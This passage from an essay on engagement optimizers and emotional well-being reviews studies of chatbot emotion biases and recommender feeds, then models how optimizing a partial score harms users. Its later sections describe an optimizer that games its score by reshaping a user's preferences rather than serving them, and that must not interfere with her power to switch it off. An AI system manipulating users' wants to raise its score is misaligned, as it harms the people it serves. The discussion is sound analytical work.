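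Chatbots did not show the same tilt toward excitement in their words. Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally feel each of 39 states. Calm averaged 4.93 and excitement 4.52 with English prompts, and 4.72 and 4.12 with Chinese prompts. People in the meta-analysis also rated calm above excitement. When asked to describe its ideal state, GPT-4o used an average of only 0.06 excited words per answer, so two OpenAI products leaned in opposite directions.

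These ratings are weak evidence of how a chatbot talks to its users. ERNIE gave calm the top rating in every run with English prompts, which no group of people would do. Hu and colleagues suspect that training with human feedback makes chatbots sound like cheerful assistants who approve of every pleasant feeling, but they did not test this explanation.

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots interpreting other people's feelings name activated emotions too often and quiet ones too rarely. They gave 17 models short scenes, some with pictures, and asked what the person in each scene felt. The models chose from 14 emotions in seven languages, and native speakers supplied the correct answers. On scenes with pictures, the models overused surprise and amusement and underused contentment.

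Dai and colleagues measured the lean in each quarter of the circle of feelings by subtracting the share of scenes that people placed there from the share that the model placed there. On written scenes, GPT-4o's share for activated pleasant feelings was 14.2 percentage points higher than people's. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards activated unpleasant feelings instead, by 10.6 points. The quarters are rough, since surprise counts as pleasant and desire counts as quiet. The scenes were also deliberately difficult. Dai and colleagues kept only those likely to evoke different emotions in different cultures, and even the best model was right less than half the time on average.

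This bias matters when an optimizer relies on a chatbot to judge its success. If the woman wrote that she had spent the afternoon in the garden wanting nothing, a chatbot with this bias might miss her contentment. The bias may also have affected the image sorting in Hu and colleagues' study, but the same judges sorted both sets, so the difference between the generators is more credible than the exact counts.

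Companies could change the tone. *AI with Emotions* (2025) found that GPT-4 and several other models could write in any requested mood on the circle, including quiet, pleasant ones. The default tone also varies by model. In simulated conversations in *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025), Llama 3 expressed less arousal when its mood was more pleasant, while Mistral expressed more.

Some biases concern pleasantness rather than arousal. *Position* (2025) tested reward models, which score images and can serve as targets when companies train image generators. Researchers edited happy faces to look sad, angry or afraid, then checked whether a reward model would pick the unhappy face when the request called for it. Based on the results, they warned of "toxic positivity", although they noted that earlier research found image generators leaning towards negative emotion. The test did not compare calm happy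 faces with excited ones.

### What recommenders show people

Recommenders are closer to the optimizer in the ten-hour model because they choose how people spend their time. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) followed chains of recommended videos. They opened 4,542 starting videos in browsers with no viewing history and scrolled through 50 recommendations from each, using three watching times. The sample size of 685,842 counts every position in these chains, so the same video can appear more than once. The recommendations moved quickly from politics to entertainment and favoured joyful or neutral videos.

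The labels cannot show whether YouTube favours excitement over calm. GPT-4o sorted each title and transcript into joy, sadness, anger, fear or neutral, so a video of a quiet garden could count as joyful or neutral. Its emotion labels were right about 67 per cent of the time on two test datasets from other sources. The browsers had no history, so the results reflect what YouTube shows a stranger, not someone who often watches calm videos.

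The outcome seems to depend on video format. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) reports that joy rose and neutral content fell along chains of Shorts, while neutral content rose along chains of longer videos. Anger fell in both. If much of the neutral content is calm, Shorts replace calm with joy and longer videos do the reverse, but the neutral content could as easily be dull.

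Only one of these studies asked people what they wanted to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the top ten from Twitter's usual feed, which ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, repost, linger or otherwise engage. The other was the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel.

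The engagement feed increased all four emotions that the researchers measured in readers: anger by 0.27 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.12, happiness by 0.12 and sadness by 0.09. Anger, a high-arousal emotion, rose most, but the effect was not purely a rise in arousal because sadness, which is usually low-arousal, also rose. Readers wanted tweets from the engagement feed only slightly more than the others (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18).

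There is moderate evidence that some AI systems lean towards activated feelings, and some evidence that a feed tuned for engagement differs from what people say they want. Evidence is still missing on how the mix of calm and excitement that a system gives its users compares with the mix they would choose.

### Leaving, resting and capping the score

The woman can delete the app, which limits the harm, but perhaps not by much. Suppose she values excitement and calm equally and would have one exciting hour and nine calm ones without the app, for a welfare of 4.00. She has no reason to leave until the app plans more than nine exciting hours. If leaving also lowers her welfare by 0.5, perhaps because her friends use it, the app can plan up to 9.87 exciting hours and leave her about eight minutes of calm.

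Leaving protects her much better if she prefers calm, because her day without the app is already close to the best one. The app can plan only about 3.2 exciting hours before she does better alone. The threat of leaving works for people who have a good alternative and notice that the app is making their days worse, but neither condition is certain. Time spent is a weak sign that people are better off. Twitter's own tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed than with the chronological feed, although they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed.

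Another objection draws on Mill's idea that excitement and calm support each other. If a tired person cannot get excited, even an optimizer that cares only about excitement will let her rest. Suppose the excitement the app records is the number of exciting hours multiplied by the square root of the calm ones:

score = h × √c

The app would then plan about 6.7 exciting hours and 3.3 calm ones. If the woman values both equally, her welfare is only 1.4 per cent below its maximum.

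This is the best objection, but it works only if excitement depends strongly on rest. If ten hours of rest only doubled the excitement of each exciting hour, so that the score was h × (1 + c ÷ 10), the app would still plan ten exciting hours. Even with the strong dependence, the app supplies only as much calm as excitement needs, so a woman who prefers calm would lose about 12 per cent.

A third possibility is to cap the score, for example by giving no credit for more than five exciting hours. If the rest of the day goes to calm, someone who values exciting and calm hours equally gets her best day. Someone who values either kind twice as much as the other loses only 5 per cent, whereas she can lose 55 per cent with an uncapped score.

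However, the cap does not reward the app for making the other five hours calm. If the app filled them with advertisements worth nothing to the woman with equal weights, her welfare would be 2.24, half her best and lower than under the uncapped score. Setting the cap also requires someone to judge how much excitement is enough. A cap on bodily arousal would still not distinguish five exciting hours from five frightening ones.

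### Scoring both kinds of state

The obvious remedy is to count calm as well, but the score has to give less credit for each extra hour of the same kind. If it simply adds hours, with a credit of 1 for an exciting hour and 0.9 for a calm one, the app will make all ten hours exciting, because any mixture scores less than 10. If the score is √h + √c, where h and c are the exciting and calm hours, the app plans five hours of each. A woman who values one kind twice as much as the other then gets 5 per cent less value than her best plan would give.

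The score also needs a way to detect calm. A wristband may not distinguish contentment from boredom, so an app that relied on one could fill the five quiet hours with whatever costs least, such as a waiting screen. The woman would then have a perfect score but only half the welfare she could have had. A questionnaire with words for both calm and contentment would make this harder, because a bored person can say that she is bored.

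Adding calm to the score also does not protect other things that the score omits. Suppose the woman values time spent helping her family as much as calm and excitement, and all three must share the ten hours. On her best day, she spends about 3.3 hours on each, and her welfare is 5.48. Maximizing a score that counts only excitement lowers her welfare by 42 per cent from this level, and maximizing one that counts excitement and calm lowers it by 18 per cent. The second score is much better, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result still applies to it, and she spends no time helping her family.

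### Changing the score over time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the optimizer from changing anything the score omits. This does little in the ten-hour model, because keeping the nine calm hours fixed leaves no room for more excitement. It helps when some hours are wasted. If the woman had one exciting hour, seven calm ones and two spent doing nothing useful, the app could turn the wasted hours into exciting ones and raise her welfare by 20 per cent without reducing her calm hours. In practice, though, a designer who forgot to include something in the score may also forget to protect it.

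The other remedy is to keep updating the score. At regular intervals, the person checks her situation and tells the optimizer to work on whatever she now values most at the margin. If she weights excitement and calm equally, then when she has one exciting hour and nine calm ones, a little more excitement is worth three times as much to her as a little more calm, so she rewards excitement. At five hours of each, a little more of either is worth the same, and she tells the optimizer to stop.

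Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves welfare under some conditions:

- The optimizer does not waste what it takes away, so every calm minute lost becomes an exciting one.
- It changes things slowly compared with how often the person checks.
- It does not interfere with her power to change the score or switch it off.

Without the condition about waste, the only way to guarantee that the optimizer does no harm is to switch it off immediately. If the person combines the two remedies, scoring the most and least valued things at each step and holding the rest fixed, welfare approaches its highest possible level.

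The woman could update the score just by answering one question each evening about whether she would like the next day to be more exciting or calmer. She would not need to know her weights, but she would need to notice a loss of calm before it became serious, and an app that changed her whole week overnight would not give her time to do so.

### Asking people what they want

Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each of about 20 they had read, then built each person a new feed from the ten that person wanted most. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in the engagement feed, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way.

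The feed ranked by what people said they wanted also showed them fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers then broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Asking people made the feed more pleasant, but the designers still had to decide what else mattered. The analysis was exploratory, and about half of the tweets in the pool came from the engagement feed, so nobody knows how the method would work on all of Twitter.

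Asking about one item at a time can also miss the value of calm. In the ten-hour model, every exciting hour adds to the woman's welfare, so she could honestly say yes to each of ten exciting activities if nobody mentioned the calm they would replace. A better question would ask about the whole day, for example which of two complete plans she prefers.

People's answers may also be hard to get. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, and mostly rank by engagement. If only a few people answer, the app has to estimate everyone else's answers, and may do so from the same clicks and viewing times that caused the problem.

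### Targeting each person's ideal

An app could instead learn how calm and how excited each person would like to feel, and plan their day to match. Recommenders that adapt to feelings already exist, and *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) sorts them by whether they respond to users' attitudes, emotions, moods or some combination. A designer could also have them respond to how a person would like to feel, which is different from all three.

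If the app had the woman's exact weights, it would plan her best day. If she prefers calm but the app uses weights that favour excitement, perhaps based on her age or nationality, it will plan eight exciting hours, and she will lose 20 per cent of her maximum welfare. That is still less than the 55 per cent she would lose if the app maximized an excitement score.

The more serious problem is that the app can meet her ideal by changing it. Scores based on how far people fall short of their ideals have the same problem. Suppose she wants two exciting hours, the app's most profitable plan has eight, and the score measures how close her day comes to what she wants. The app could remove six exciting hours, or keep the plan and persuade her to want eight. If moving the plan costs the company 1 per hour and moving her ideal costs 0.2, reaching the maximum score costs 6 by changing the plan and 1.2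 by changing her ideal. An optimizer that tries many things and keeps what raises the score could find the cheaper way without anyone at the company intending it.

Asking her may not reveal that anything went wrong. The day with eight exciting hours is worth 5.66 by her old weights but 7.07 by her new ones, which is the most she can get, so she may sincerely thank the app. Whether it has harmed her depends partly on how her ideal changed, as with Elster's adaptive preferences. Someone who learned to love football from a friend has also changed her weights, and few people would call that harm.

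There is little direct evidence that recommenders change people's ideals about calm and excitement, though the storybook and meditation experiments show that ideals can change, at least for a while. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* proposes that people who see many arousing videos respond less to each one and come to need stronger ones. A recommender that keeps testing new videos and repeating what works might offer increasingly intense material in response. This is a hypothesis, and the article warns against reading too much into the comparison with addiction. If the hypothesis is right, the woman's videos might get more exciting each month without her enjoying them more.

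*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) presents a recommender meant to improve well-being, and its ethical statement warns of unintended emotional manipulation. The statement calls for user consent, open explanations of recommendations and user controls. These requirements are sensible, but consent given at the start does not cover a change of taste that nobody foresaw. Controls help only while people still want them, and a user who has come to find calm dull may never use them.

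A randomized comparison would detect the change better. The company, or preferably someone independent, could ask people how they would ideally like to feel, give the app to a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone again six months later. If the users' ideals had moved towards excitement and the others' had not, the app would be the likely cause. The comparison would not show whether the change was bad, but it would stop the company from treating an ideal the app had produced as independent evidence that the app was working.

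A planner could also judge each day by both the old weights and the new ones. A day with five hours of each is worth 6.71 to the woman whether she prefers calm or excitement, while a day with eight exciting hours and two calm ones is worth 7.07 if she prefers excitement and 5.66 if she prefers calm. The even split gives her 5 per cent less welfare than her best day under either preference, but the app would gain nothing by changing her preference.
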